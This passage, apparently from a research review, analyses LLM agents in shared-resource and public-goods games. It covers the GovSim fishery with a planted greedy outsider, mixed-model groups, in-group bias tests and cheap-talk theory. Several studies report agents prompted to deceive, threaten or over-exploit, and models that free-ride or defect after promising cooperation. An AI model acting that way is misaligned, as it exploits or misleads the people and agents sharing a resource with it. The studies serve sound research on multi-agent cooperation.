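GVSR, a pipeline that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes a month-by-month plan for the outsider and revises it during the game. The table shows how the groups did with and without an outsider, averaged over the six behaviours.

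| Model | Survival rate without outsider | Survival rate with outsider | Months survived without outsider | Months survived with outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.0 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.33 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

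The paper's abstract describes groups without an outsider as perfectly stable, but this is true only of the two GPT models. These models provide the clearest evidence of the outsider's effect, because their groups never failed on their own and nearly always failed with an outsider. Mistral 7B destroyed the resource in the first month with or without an outsider, so its results can't be used to measure that effect.

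Kulshreshtha and colleagues compared the six behaviours in the fishery using GPT-4.1-mini. First-mover advantage and greedy exploitation destroyed the stock fastest, followed by threats and panic buying, then deception, and finally punishment. This order probably reflects how soon the outsider starts taking large amounts under each plan. In the paper's sample plan for punishment, for example, the outsider takes 6 to 8 tons a month for six months, then switches to 40 tons in month seven. The plan specifies in advance which agent will break the limit and provoke this increase.

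### Whether the insiders could have saved the lake

Kulshreshtha and colleagues report how long the resource lasted, the agents' average gain and how unequal the gains were. They do not report how much the three insiders caught before and after the outsider's conduct became clear, so their results show that the system failed, but not whether the insiders ignored the outsider, copied it, or tried to compensate and failed.

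Some arithmetic shows what compensation would have required. If the sustainability threshold is f and the outsider takes o tons, each of n insiders can take at most

c = (f − o) / n

without shrinking the stock. In the sample plan for greedy exploitation, the outsider takes 25 tons a month. With a full lake and three insiders, c is (50 − 25) / 3, or about 8.3 tons.

GPT-4.1-mini agents averaged 10 tons each a month when there was no outsider. If three insiders keep taking 10 tons while the outsider takes 25, the lake starts successive months with 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons, and is empty in month four. Each insider ends with about 37 tons. If each insider instead takes two tons less from the start, or 8 tons a month, the total taken is 49 tons a month, the lake stays full, and each insider ends the year with 96 tons.

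No GPT-4.1-mini group with an outsider lasted the year. Either the insiders did not make this cut in time or the outsider took more than 25 tons. The second explanation is plausible, because the prompt for greedy exploitation also tells the agent to deplete the area as quickly as possible. Once an outsider takes 50 tons or more from a full lake, c falls to zero or below, and the insiders cannot maintain the stock even if they catch nothing. The fastest collapses may therefore show only how much damage one agent can do, regardless of how the other three behave.

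An experiment on how insiders respond to an outsider needs one that takes enough to matter, but not so much that they cannot offset it. If three insiders normally take 10 tons each, the outsider's fixed catch must be more than 20 tons and less than 50.

### Groups that are half selfish

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) varied the number of greedy agents, simulating villages of ten fishers in which all, half or none began with a selfish strategy. A selfish villager might start with "Take as much as you can before others do", and an altruistic one with "Preserve the lake for future generations".

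The game differs from GovSim in several ways. Each villager chooses how much effort to put into fishing, without a formula that relates effort to long-term results. Villagers must eat a fixed amount every round, so they can starve by fishing too little. They see each other's effort and earnings, can pay to fine one another, and vote on a nonbinding shared policy. A run ends when the stock collapses, a villager starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

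The effect of selfishness depended on the model and on how quickly fish regrew. When fish regrew slowly, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if everyone started out altruistic, while smaller models collapsed early regardless. When fish regrew quickly, the smaller models tended to last longer if everyone started out selfish, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved. The mix of strategies explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in survival time in either environment. The choice of model explained 6 per cent when fish regrew slowly and 28 per cent when they regrew quickly.

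The small effect does not show that altruists can restrain selfish neighbours, because the villagers rewrite their own strategies every round and a selfish villager may stop being selfish early on. GovSim's newcomer, by contrast, has a standing instruction to put profit first. With five selfish villagers out of ten, the selfish ones may also respond to each other as much as to the altruists.

In one variation of the experiment, Gupta and colleagues let three of the models vote on a shared policy but hid the other villagers' results. Villages that started out selfish lasted 38 rounds on average, compared with 27 for villages of all three types together. The researchers suggest that seeing others' results can destabilise a selfish group, because villagers copy whoever is doing well in the short term. An insider might copy an outsider for the same reason, even without wanting to retaliate.

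### Changing the rules during a collapse

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let GovSim agents make binding rules, which they cannot do in the basic fishery. After each harvest, the five agents can propose laws written as short Python programs. The software tests each proposed law and shows the agents a preview of its effects. A law passes by majority vote, and the software then applies it in every later round. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move money between agents or remove a member.

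Each agent needs 7 tons a round and drops out if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. Rehm compared three versions of the lake using eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When the lake could feed everyone, 75.0 per cent of groups with lawmaking lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of groups without it. This difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons. When the lake gradually shrank until it could no longer support five agents, the figures were 2.5 per cent with lawmaking and 0 per cent without it.

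The study had no planted greedy agent, so it shows how willing agents are to use tools that would work against one, but not whether they would use them for that purpose. Catch limits made up 46.6 per cent of proposals, and 35 per cent of them passed. A catch limit would stop a greedy agent directly, because the software enforces it against every member. Proposals whose preview named an agent for removal made up 16.9 per cent, and only 1.6 per cent of them passed.

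Agents' votes depended heavily on how a removal was presented. In a separate test on a single law, agents approved the law in 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent who would be removed, and in 55 per cent when the removal would take effect only in a later round and the preview showed no victim. Most of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

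The reluctance to remove members may not extend to a greedy outsider, because the agents at risk of removal had usually done nothing wrong. They were at risk because the lake could not feed everyone. In another test, Rehm told voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The proposed removal met none of these conditions, and support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling voters that the removed agent would die reduced support by only 10 points. An outsider that had taken 40 tons in full view and ignored a warning would meet all three conditions, and it would have only one of the five votes.

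When the lake could not feed everyone, groups that started with a shared fund of 100 units avoided starvation in 11 of 40 runs, and all five members remained in ten of those. Groups that used extended reasoning also avoided starvation in 11 runs, but they removed members in all of them.

### Poor arithmetic or a failed response to greed

A group may also collapse for reasons unrelated to greed. If a model can't work out how much the stock will regrow, its group will empty the lake with or without a greedy member. Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested never sustained a resource for a full year even in ordinary groups, so adding a greedy member to those groups would reveal little.

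Newer models can also overuse a shared resource when there is no greedy outsider in the group. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had four copies of one model draw electricity from a shared reserve that regrows. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3, and told each agent to keep its own supply going. The agents could not talk or see what the others withdrew. All three models preserved the reserve when the group's demand stayed within the most that the reserve could replace in a round. When demand exceeded that limit by 20 per cent, the group's requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the limit, which was roughly all the agents needed. The reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds.

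Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what an ideal planner would do for the whole group, and what four purely self-interested but far-sighted users would do. The planner and the users would both preserve the reserve if service in the next round counted for 95 per cent as much as service now, so self-interest alone does not explain the depletion. The agents behaved like users who give the future less weight, but the researchers base this comparison on the path of the reserve, which could look the same if the agents had miscalculated.

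GovSim's sub-skill tests help distinguish whether a model can calculate a sustainable catch from whether it chooses one. Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 problems per test, outside the game. In one test, the model had to calculate the largest catch per person that would maintain the stock if everyone caught the same amount. In another, it only had to say how much it would catch, and any answer within the sustainable limit counted as correct. The table compares some of the scores with how long ordinary groups of the same model survived.

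| Model and scenario | Calculated the limit correctly | Chose a sustainable amount | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fishery | 97% | 53% | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o, pasture | 86% | 27% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o, river | 76% | 9% | 9.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, river | 100% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, fishery | 100% | 4% | 1.0 |

Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus could calculate the limit every time in these scenarios, but they seldom used the calculation when deciding how much to take, and their groups destroyed the resource in the first month. Across all the models, the share of sustainable choices accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time, and the share of correct calculations for 76 per cent.

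In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory as a reminder that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. GPT-4o groups then survived in all 15 runs, up from 8, and Llama 3 70B groups survived in 10 of 15, up from none. Since Llama could already calculate this amount, the reminder probably helped by bringing it into the model's reasoning at the right moment.

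These tests still do not measure whether a model can calculate the lower limit needed to allow for a greedy outsider. The correct answer in all the limit problems is an equal share, even in a version that does not tell the model to assume equal catches. A model that gave a lower number to allow for the outsider would lose marks. The reminder has the same weakness because it also states an equal share as the limit.

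Poor arithmetic is least convincing as an explanation for GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, because their groups never overused the resource until Kulshreshtha and colleagues added an outsider. Even so, the insiders may have understood that they needed to cut their catch but refused to do so for the outsider's benefit, or they may never have worked out that cutting to 8 tons each would be enough. Researchers could help to distinguish these explanations by asking the same models, outside the game, how much three fishers can take when a fourth always takes 25 tons.

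## Outsiders that run on another model or belong to another group

A group can contain an uncooperative agent even if nobody has told any of its members to be greedy. When agents from different companies share a resource, they may run on different models, and one model may contribute less or take more than the rest. An agent can also be an outsider because it carries another group's name, even if it cooperates as well as the others.

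### One unreliable model and a shared target

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) mixed five models in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool and then sees what each of the others paid. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all the players' savings with probability p, which the prompt states. If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps the other 20. If they all pay nothing, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so the target is worth reaching only if p is above one half.

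Qwen3-235B was the least reliable of the five models. In all-Qwen groups, most players contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and none of the 60 games reached the target. The researchers then tested every pair of models in six-player groups, with one to five seats for each model. The table shows how often groups reached the target as the number of Qwen players increased. It pools results across risks of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, with 30 games for each mixture and 60 for each single-model group.

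| Model in the other seats | No Qwen | 1 Qwen | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 77% | 70% | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 37% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 30% | 7% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 83% | 0% |

These percentages reflect only whether the pool reached 120 units, so a group that ended on 118 counts as a failure just like one that ended on 20. They don't measure how the other players reacted to Qwen, and those players had little chance to react because Qwen usually contributed its share until the last round. When the pool stood at 108 before the last round, so that 2 units from each player would complete it, Qwen contributed nothing in 92 per cent of its decisions, compared with 0.1 per cent for Gemini.

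Most groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent miss the 120-unit target because each Gemini agent contributes exactly its share of 20 units. Qwen contributes 18, which leaves the pool 2 units short. Claude agents usually contribute about 21 units each, so five of them contribute about 105 and Qwen needs to contribute only about 15.

Claude paid about the same whichever model it was grouped with, so it was not compensating for the other players. A single Claude paid 21.4 units beside five Qwens and 20.9 beside five Geminis. To make up for five Qwens that paid 18 units each, it would have had to pay 30. Claude's habit of overpaying does not explain the whole difference, because Qwen also paid more when it was with Claude. A lone Qwen averaged 20.5 units beside Claudes and 18.9 beside Geminis.

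Qwen's last move was unprofitable. If the other five players pay their final 2 units, a player who also pays ends with 20 units. A player who skips the payment keeps 22 units but may lose them, leaving an average of 19.8 at a 10 per cent risk, 11 at 50 per cent and 2.2 at 90 per cent. In the games at 90 per cent risk with one Qwen and five Geminis, the expected payoff averaged 9.5 units for Qwen and 9.2 for each Gemini, less than half of what each player earns in a group of six Geminis.

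Qwen's unreliability also depended on the prompt, which contains two hints at an equal split. When the researchers removed the hints, Qwen paid 34.7 units on average in groups of its own and reached the target. When they instead used neutral wording and told each player that only its own final cash mattered, it paid 8.2. They ran the mixed groups only with the original prompt, so the table can't show whether Qwen would be as unreliable in those groups under other wordings.

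Qwen could still look like the better choice to someone comparing players within a group. For two players i and j in the same game, who paid xᵢ and xⱼ, the difference in expected payoff is

uᵢ − uⱼ = c(xⱼ − xᵢ),

where c is 1 if the group reached the target and 1 − p if it did not. Unless the catastrophe is certain, whoever paid less earns more, even if the missing payment ruined the group. Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens when agents copy models that earn more. In a population of just six agents, who all play together, Qwen became the most common model. At 90 per cent risk, groups then reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, which played in random groups of six, Gemini took over at risks of 50 and 90 per cent, and every group succeeded.

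### Whether the models adjust to their partners

The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* suggests that the models ignore what their partners do. To test this, the researchers placed one model with five programmed partners that always paid the same amount. The table gives the average number of units the model paid. For partners that paid nothing, it separates the model's payments before and after the target became impossible to reach.

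| Model | Partners pay 0: target still possible | Partners pay 0: target impossible | Partners pay 2 | Partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

Four of the five models clearly did adjust to the type of partner, which accounted for 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what they paid. The exception was Grok, whose total depended mostly on whether it happened to open with 2 units or 4. The title better describes how the models treated risk. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, accounted for at most 5 per cent of the variation in the same four models. In groups of their own, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna kept paying even when the risk was zero and the payments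 achieved nothing.

The models also adjusted less than a player maximising its own payoff would. Such a player would pay nothing if its partners always paid 0, because its 40 units alone can't reach the target, and nothing if they always paid 4, because they would reach it by themselves. A model that doesn't know its partners follow a script has some reason to pay in the early rounds while it learns what they do. That reason is gone once the target is out of reach, and Claude, Gemini and Luna then almost completely stopped paying.

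Qwen contributed about 30 units when its partners contributed nothing, far more than when they contributed their share. This looks like compensation for the partners' missing contributions, but it could not have met the target, and Qwen contributed 12 of those units after the target had become impossible to reach. The prompt lists past contributions without adding them up, so Qwen may not have calculated how far short the pool was.

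All five programmed partners always behave alike, so none of these tests has a single defector among players who cooperate. The tests show how a model treats a group that has failed, rather than a group with one bad member.

The mixed games with Grok 4.20 show the opposite problem, a partner that pays too much. As the number of Grok players rose from one to five, the average payment per player fell from 20.9 to 16.1 units for Claude, from 19.5 to 14.6 for Gemini and from 18.7 to 10.5 for Luna. Claude and Gemini mostly stopped paying once the pool was full, which harms nobody, but about two-thirds of Luna's shortfall came before then. Luna pays a fair share with most partners but lets a generous one cover much of the cost.

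### Grok and Qwen in mixed groups

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a public goods game with five players and 20 rounds. Each player gets 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to contribute. The multiplier is 1.6, so a contributed token returns 0.32 tokens to each player. The full design, called the Hierarchical Game, can add messages, elections and a manager who rewards and punishes. Every agent is prompted to maximise its own earnings.

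In June 2026, the researchers first tested groups whose players all ran on the same model, without messages or a manager. They counted a player as cooperating in any round where it contributed more than zero.

| Model | Rounds with a contribution | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.44 |
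| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.52 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0.00 |

Claude's 100 per cent therefore means that it always gave something, and it gave half of what it had. Some of the other baselines differed in a second experiment under the same conditions, where Gemini contributed in 55.5 per cent of rounds, DeepSeek in 97 per cent and Grok in 4.5 per cent. Only Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen behaved nearly the same both times. Grok 3's low contributions also contrast with Grok 4.20's overpayment in the collective-risk game, but the model, rules and prompt all differed.

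Seyedin and colleagues then formed groups from five of the six models, leaving out a different model each time. They also formed one group of four Claudes and a Qwen. These groups had no manager, but their members could send messages. Each combination of models played only two games. The last column shows how much players gave on average in the rounds when they gave anything. It is the average contribution divided by the share of rounds with a contribution.

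| Group | Rounds with a contribution | Average contribution | Average when contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but Qwen | 99.5% | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| All but Gemini | 90.0% | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| All but DeepSeek | 86.5% | 12.9 | 14.9 |
| All but Grok | 85.5% | 17.1 | 20.0 |
| All but GPT-4o | 84.0% | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| All but Claude | 80.5% | 12.9 | 16.0 |
| Four Claudes and a Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 | 19.6 |

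The researchers do not give the cooperative models' own contributions, but the last column partly shows whether they cut back. In the group without Grok and the group without GPT-4o, everyone who contributed gave about 20 tokens, the maximum, so nobody there responded to Qwen by giving a little less. Some players could have stopped contributing altogether, but Qwen alone could account for every zero in the group without Grok, and Qwen and Grok together could account for every zero in the other groups.

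The evidence is less clear for the groups without Gemini, DeepSeek or Claude. Contributors there gave between 14 and 16 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 in the group without Qwen. The cooperative models may have cut back, but small contributions from Qwen and Grok would lower the average too. In every group that contained both Qwen and Grok, their contributions drifted towards zero by round 20.

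The cooperative models had some reason to tolerate one defector. If four players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, each contributor gets back 25.6 tokens, still more than the 20 it would have if nobody contributed. With two defectors, each of the three contributors gets back 19.2 tokens, slightly less than if nobody contributed.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group without a manager can limit the damage from one defector but not two. Their table contradicts this. The group without Grok had only one known defector, Qwen, yet it cooperated about as little as the groups with both. Grok alone did little damage. The exception to Qwen's defection is the group with four Claudes, where Qwen must have given at least 17.5 tokens on average, because the Claudes could give at most 20 each.

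Messages account for some of that change, since Qwen contributed in 62 per cent of rounds when it could talk to other Qwens. But it averaged only 5.7 tokens in those groups, so being with Claudes seems to have mattered too. With only two games, it is hard to tell whether Claude is unusually good at this or four identical partners set a clearer example than four different ones.

### A weaker model in the fishery

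*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the GovSim study and added fisheries shared by groups of different models. These mixed groups combined GPT-4o-mini with either DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4-turbo. Groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini had emptied the lake at once, while those made up only of one of the other two models had lasted the full twelve months. The averages reported for the mixed groups are consistent with three runs of each combination.

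| Five fishers | Survival rate | Average months survived | Average tons per fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 12.0 | 120.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 3.7 | 32.3 |

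A lone GPT-4o-mini took too much in the first month and cut its catch after the others talked to it. In one logged conversation, after it had caught 20 tons, DeepSeek suggested a limit of 10 tons each, and GPT-4o-mini agreed to this if everyone else kept to it. This outsider was easier to persuade than one instructed to put profit first, and it may never have understood the problem. When Curvo and colleagues added a reminder of the sustainable limit to the prompt, groups of GPT-4o-mini lasted all twelve months.

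However, a limit of 10 tons each becomes too high if one of the five fishers takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10. The lake then begins the second month with 80 tons, and the sustainable total is 40, or 8 tons each. If everyone takes 10 tons a month from then on, the stock falls to 60 tons in month three and 20 in month four, when the lake is emptied. The groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents failed after three or four months, as they would have if everyone had kept taking 10 tons.

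Curvo and colleagues report that the DeepSeek agents took less when the stock required it. With one GPT-4o-mini in the group, each fisher averaged 95.9 tons over the year. If the group had caught 60 tons in the first month and then held the stock at 80 tons, the average would have been 100. The DeepSeek agents therefore seem to have stopped the decline without restoring the stock. This is some evidence of compensation, but everyone reduced their catch, including GPT-4o-mini, and the reductions made up for a single bad month, not for a member who kept taking too much.

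### Group names without any conduct to judge

Agents in the public goods and fishery experiments could not see which model the others ran on. Seyedin and colleagues also ran groups in which the prompt named every player's model, and others in which it described the opponents as human. Neither prompt made much difference. But these groups had an elected manager and nearly always cooperated anyway, so there was little room for cooperation to increase.

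Psychologists use a simpler test, the minimal-group experiment, to see whether group membership matters by itself. People learn only that they belong to one of two arbitrary groups, then divide rewards between other people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with 64 agents in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. In one version, the middle option gave both recipients 12 points, and each step away from it took a point from one and gave it to the other.

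In this version, the agents' average choice was close to an equal split when both recipients came from the same group, but when the recipients came from different groups it was close to the option that gives 15 points to the member of the agent's own group and 9 to the other. The agents favoured their own group even when each point it gained meant two fewer for the other group. This cannot have been retaliation, because no recipient had done anything to provoke it.

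The bias disappeared when the prompt said that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm about how to treat people, which restrains the bias only when the agent believes a person is involved. The agents' choices fit that explanation but are not enough to confirm it.

The agents had no stake in these choices because they could not receive any of the points. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested how much this matters with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In one version, the agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. In a second version, it could also keep points for itself. For GPT-5.6 Terra, showing the group names increased favouritism by 9.6 points in the first version and by 2.3 in the second. Every OpenAI model with a large effect in the first version showed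 a much smaller one in the second. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 showed practically no effect in either version.

A group name alone may therefore matter little in a fishery or a public goods game, where generosity always means giving something up. Agents' past experience of other members matters more. Chen had groups of agents divide points for ten rounds before the test, and this history added between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models when they could keep points. The agents also favoured newcomers who carried their own group's name, despite never having dealt with them.

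### Not belonging and not cooperating

An "outsider" can be someone who does not belong to the group or someone who does not cooperate. Cooperation varies in the mixed-model games, but no player has a group name. Wang and colleagues vary the group names and give no player a record of past behavior. Chen varies both group names and cooperation, by replacing the real history with a scripted one.

In one script, members of each group favour each other, so the candidate from the agent's own group is also the one who has treated it well. A second script keeps this general pattern but reverses the two candidates' records. The member of the agent's own group has always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, while the member of the other group has given it 8 to 10. The agent then divides ten points and can keep some. The table shows how many more points it gave to the member of its own group than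 to the other candidate.

If the effects of group and personal record add together, half the sum of the two results estimates the effect of the group, and half the difference estimates the effect of the record.

| Model | Own member generous, other stingy | Own member stingy, other generous | Effect of group | Effect of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.97 | 4.31 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | −1.62 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
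| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | −8.85 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | −7.51 | −1.0 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | −0.24 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | −4.80 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | −4.02 | −1.6 | 2.4 |

Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous member of the other group than to the stingy member of their own, and the four smallest did the reverse. The stronger models mainly treated people as outsiders for not cooperating with them, whichever group those people belonged to. The estimates are rough, because the two scripts may not be exact mirror images. The effect of group also includes what the agent saw its group do, not just the group's name. In a script where the agent's own group favoured the other side, all fifteen models did the same.

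Chen hid the group names in these decisions, although the history still listed them. When Chen showed the names again, GPT-4.1's result rose from −1.6 points to 0.5, so it once more slightly favoured the stingy member of its own group. A visible group label can therefore outweigh a poor record in a mid-sized model.

In another script, someone is caught cheating in a tournament, and only the cheater's group varies. The GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, the other small models and o3 gave a cheater from their own group between 1 and 4.3 points more than one from the other group. But this leniency was only relative, because nearly every model gave its own group's cheater almost nothing.

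Agents reacted more broadly when members of their own group mistreated them than when outsiders did. In one script, two members of the agent's own group target it for five rounds while the rest go along with this. Afterwards, 12 of the 15 OpenAI models also gave far less to members who had taken no part, and most models kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points. Mistreatment by the other group had no consistent effect on how much agents favoured their own. An insider who defects may therefore damage cooperation within a group more than an outsider who behaves just as badly.

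A public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired more of this damage than an apology or repayment of the points. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 2.3 points if nobody had intervened, by 6.1 after an apology, by 6.9 after repayment and by 9.3 after a reprimand. The stronger models still gave the offenders themselves almost nothing.

All of this evidence comes from dividing points, where an agent that gives a stingy player nothing harms only that player. In the basic fishery, an agent cannot single out one player this way, so even a model that judges individuals by their records may end up treating the whole group alike.

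## Experiments that switch conversation on and off

In the basic fishery, an insider cannot single out an outsider by changing its own catch, but it can address the outsider by name in the monthly chat. Talk could help the insiders agree among themselves, but it could also change what the outsider does or let the outsider deceive them. An experiment that compares games with and without messages measures these effects together. If no player is an outsider, it measures only how well agents with similar aims agree.

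To isolate the effect of conversation on an outsider, researchers need to test groups with and without an outsider, both when the players can talk and when they can't. Most of the studies below cover only two or three of these four combinations.

### Why cheap talk should not matter in theory

Suppose two players exchange messages before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier. If the other player promises to cooperate, a player still earns one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whether or not the other player keeps that promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the deception incentive as the most a player can earn if everyone else does as announced, minus what it would earn by doing as it announced itself. In this game, the incentive for a player who has announced cooperation is one point, whatever the other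 player announced.

The message also carries no information about what the sender will do. A player gains 2 points if the other cooperates, whether it plans to cooperate or defect, so it has the same reason to send a friendly message in either case. A listener who understands this will ignore the message.

A formal model in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) helps to show why a rule such as "cooperate only with those who promise to" does not solve the problem. Each player first announces cooperation or stays silent, then cooperates or defects, possibly depending on the other's signal. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b. After rescaling, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 1 + r and leaves it with −r, where

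r = c / (b − c).

Players who announce cooperation, and cooperate only with others who announce it, do well among themselves and earn at least 0 against silent defectors. But a player can also announce cooperation and then defect. If b is 3 and c is 1, this liar earns 1.5 against an honest player, who loses 0.5. Two honest players earn 1 each from playing each other.

Talk can help when the players' interests are closer. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best move if the other player cooperates too, so a player who intends to cooperate has no reason to mislead. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) cites an experiment by Madmoun in which a one-word channel raised cooperation between language models in this game from 0 to 48.3 per cent. In a repeated dilemma, steady cooperation and steady defection can both be equilibria, and messages may likewise help players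 settle on cooperation. A finding that talk improves results in a twelve-month fishery is therefore consistent with the theory.

Language models might also respond to messages that a self-interested player would ignore. A message is part of the text from which the model produces its move, so it can change the move without changing any payoff. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, point out that a message may convey an intention, but may also make a model more certain of its choice or commit it to an earlier choice. Writing a message could also change a model's move if it leads the model to work out a limit it would not otherwise have considered.

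### Agreement in the fishery

To test whether talk helps insiders agree, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase from GovSim. They did this for the four models whose groups had survived in more than a tenth of ordinary runs (GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B). They report that over-use rose by 22 per cent without discussion.

Over-use is the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainable limit. The wording is unclear about whether over-use rose by 22 per cent in relative terms or by 22 percentage points. In the ordinary runs, it averaged about 24 per cent across the four models, so a relative increase would bring it to about 29 per cent and an increase in points would bring it to about 46 per cent. The paper describes the increase as marked, which fits 22 percentage points better.

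GPT-4-turbo sorted the agents' remarks into eight categories under three headings. On average, 54 per cent of remarks were negotiation, 45 per cent shared information and 1 per cent were "relational", which covers excuses and punishment. One of the researchers labelled 100 remarks by hand and chose the same category as GPT-4-turbo for 72 of them. The paper's introduction gives different figures, 21 per cent for the effect on over-use and 62 per cent for negotiation, without explaining the difference.

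At most one remark in a hundred was about punishment, so threats probably do not explain why talk helped. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Outside the game, even models that could calculate this limit seldom chose to stay within it. Talk may therefore work like the reminder described earlier, by giving each agent a suitable number just before it decides. Giving the reminder to silent groups would test this. If their over-use fell to the level of groups that talk, having the number would matter more than negotiating it.

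None of these groups had a greedy member, but Piatti and colleagues noticed that an agent who caught more than the others usually avoided discussing it and did not argue for a larger share. This suggests that an overfisher will not always negotiate, even when the agents can talk.

### Public and private messages

In June 2026, Seyedin and colleagues compared four levels of communication in their public goods game. Players could send no messages, only public messages, only private messages, or both kinds. Each group consisted of five copies of one model, had no manager and played 20 rounds. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which a player contributed anything, followed by the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

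| Messages allowed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 | Qwen Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 10.0 | 99.5%, 9.95 | 97%, 9.7 | 55.5%, 5.6 | 4.5%, 0.4 | 0%, 0.0 |
| Public only | 100%, 20.0 | 100%, 12.4 | 100%, 15.1 | 99.5%, 15.0 | 95%, 19.0 | 55.5%, 5.25 |
| Private only | 100%, 16.6 | 100%, 10.0 | 98%, 13.5 | 31.5%, 3.3 | 77.5%, 12.2 | 15.5%, 1.22 |
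| Both | 100%, 19.9 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 15.1 | 93%, 18.5 | 95%, 19.0 | 62%, 5.68 |

Public messages helped most groups agree on larger contributions. GPT-4o's contributions barely changed, while Claude, which already contributed in every round, doubled the amount it gave. Grok's figures are consistent with every player giving all 20 tokens in nineteen rounds and nothing in one, perhaps the last.

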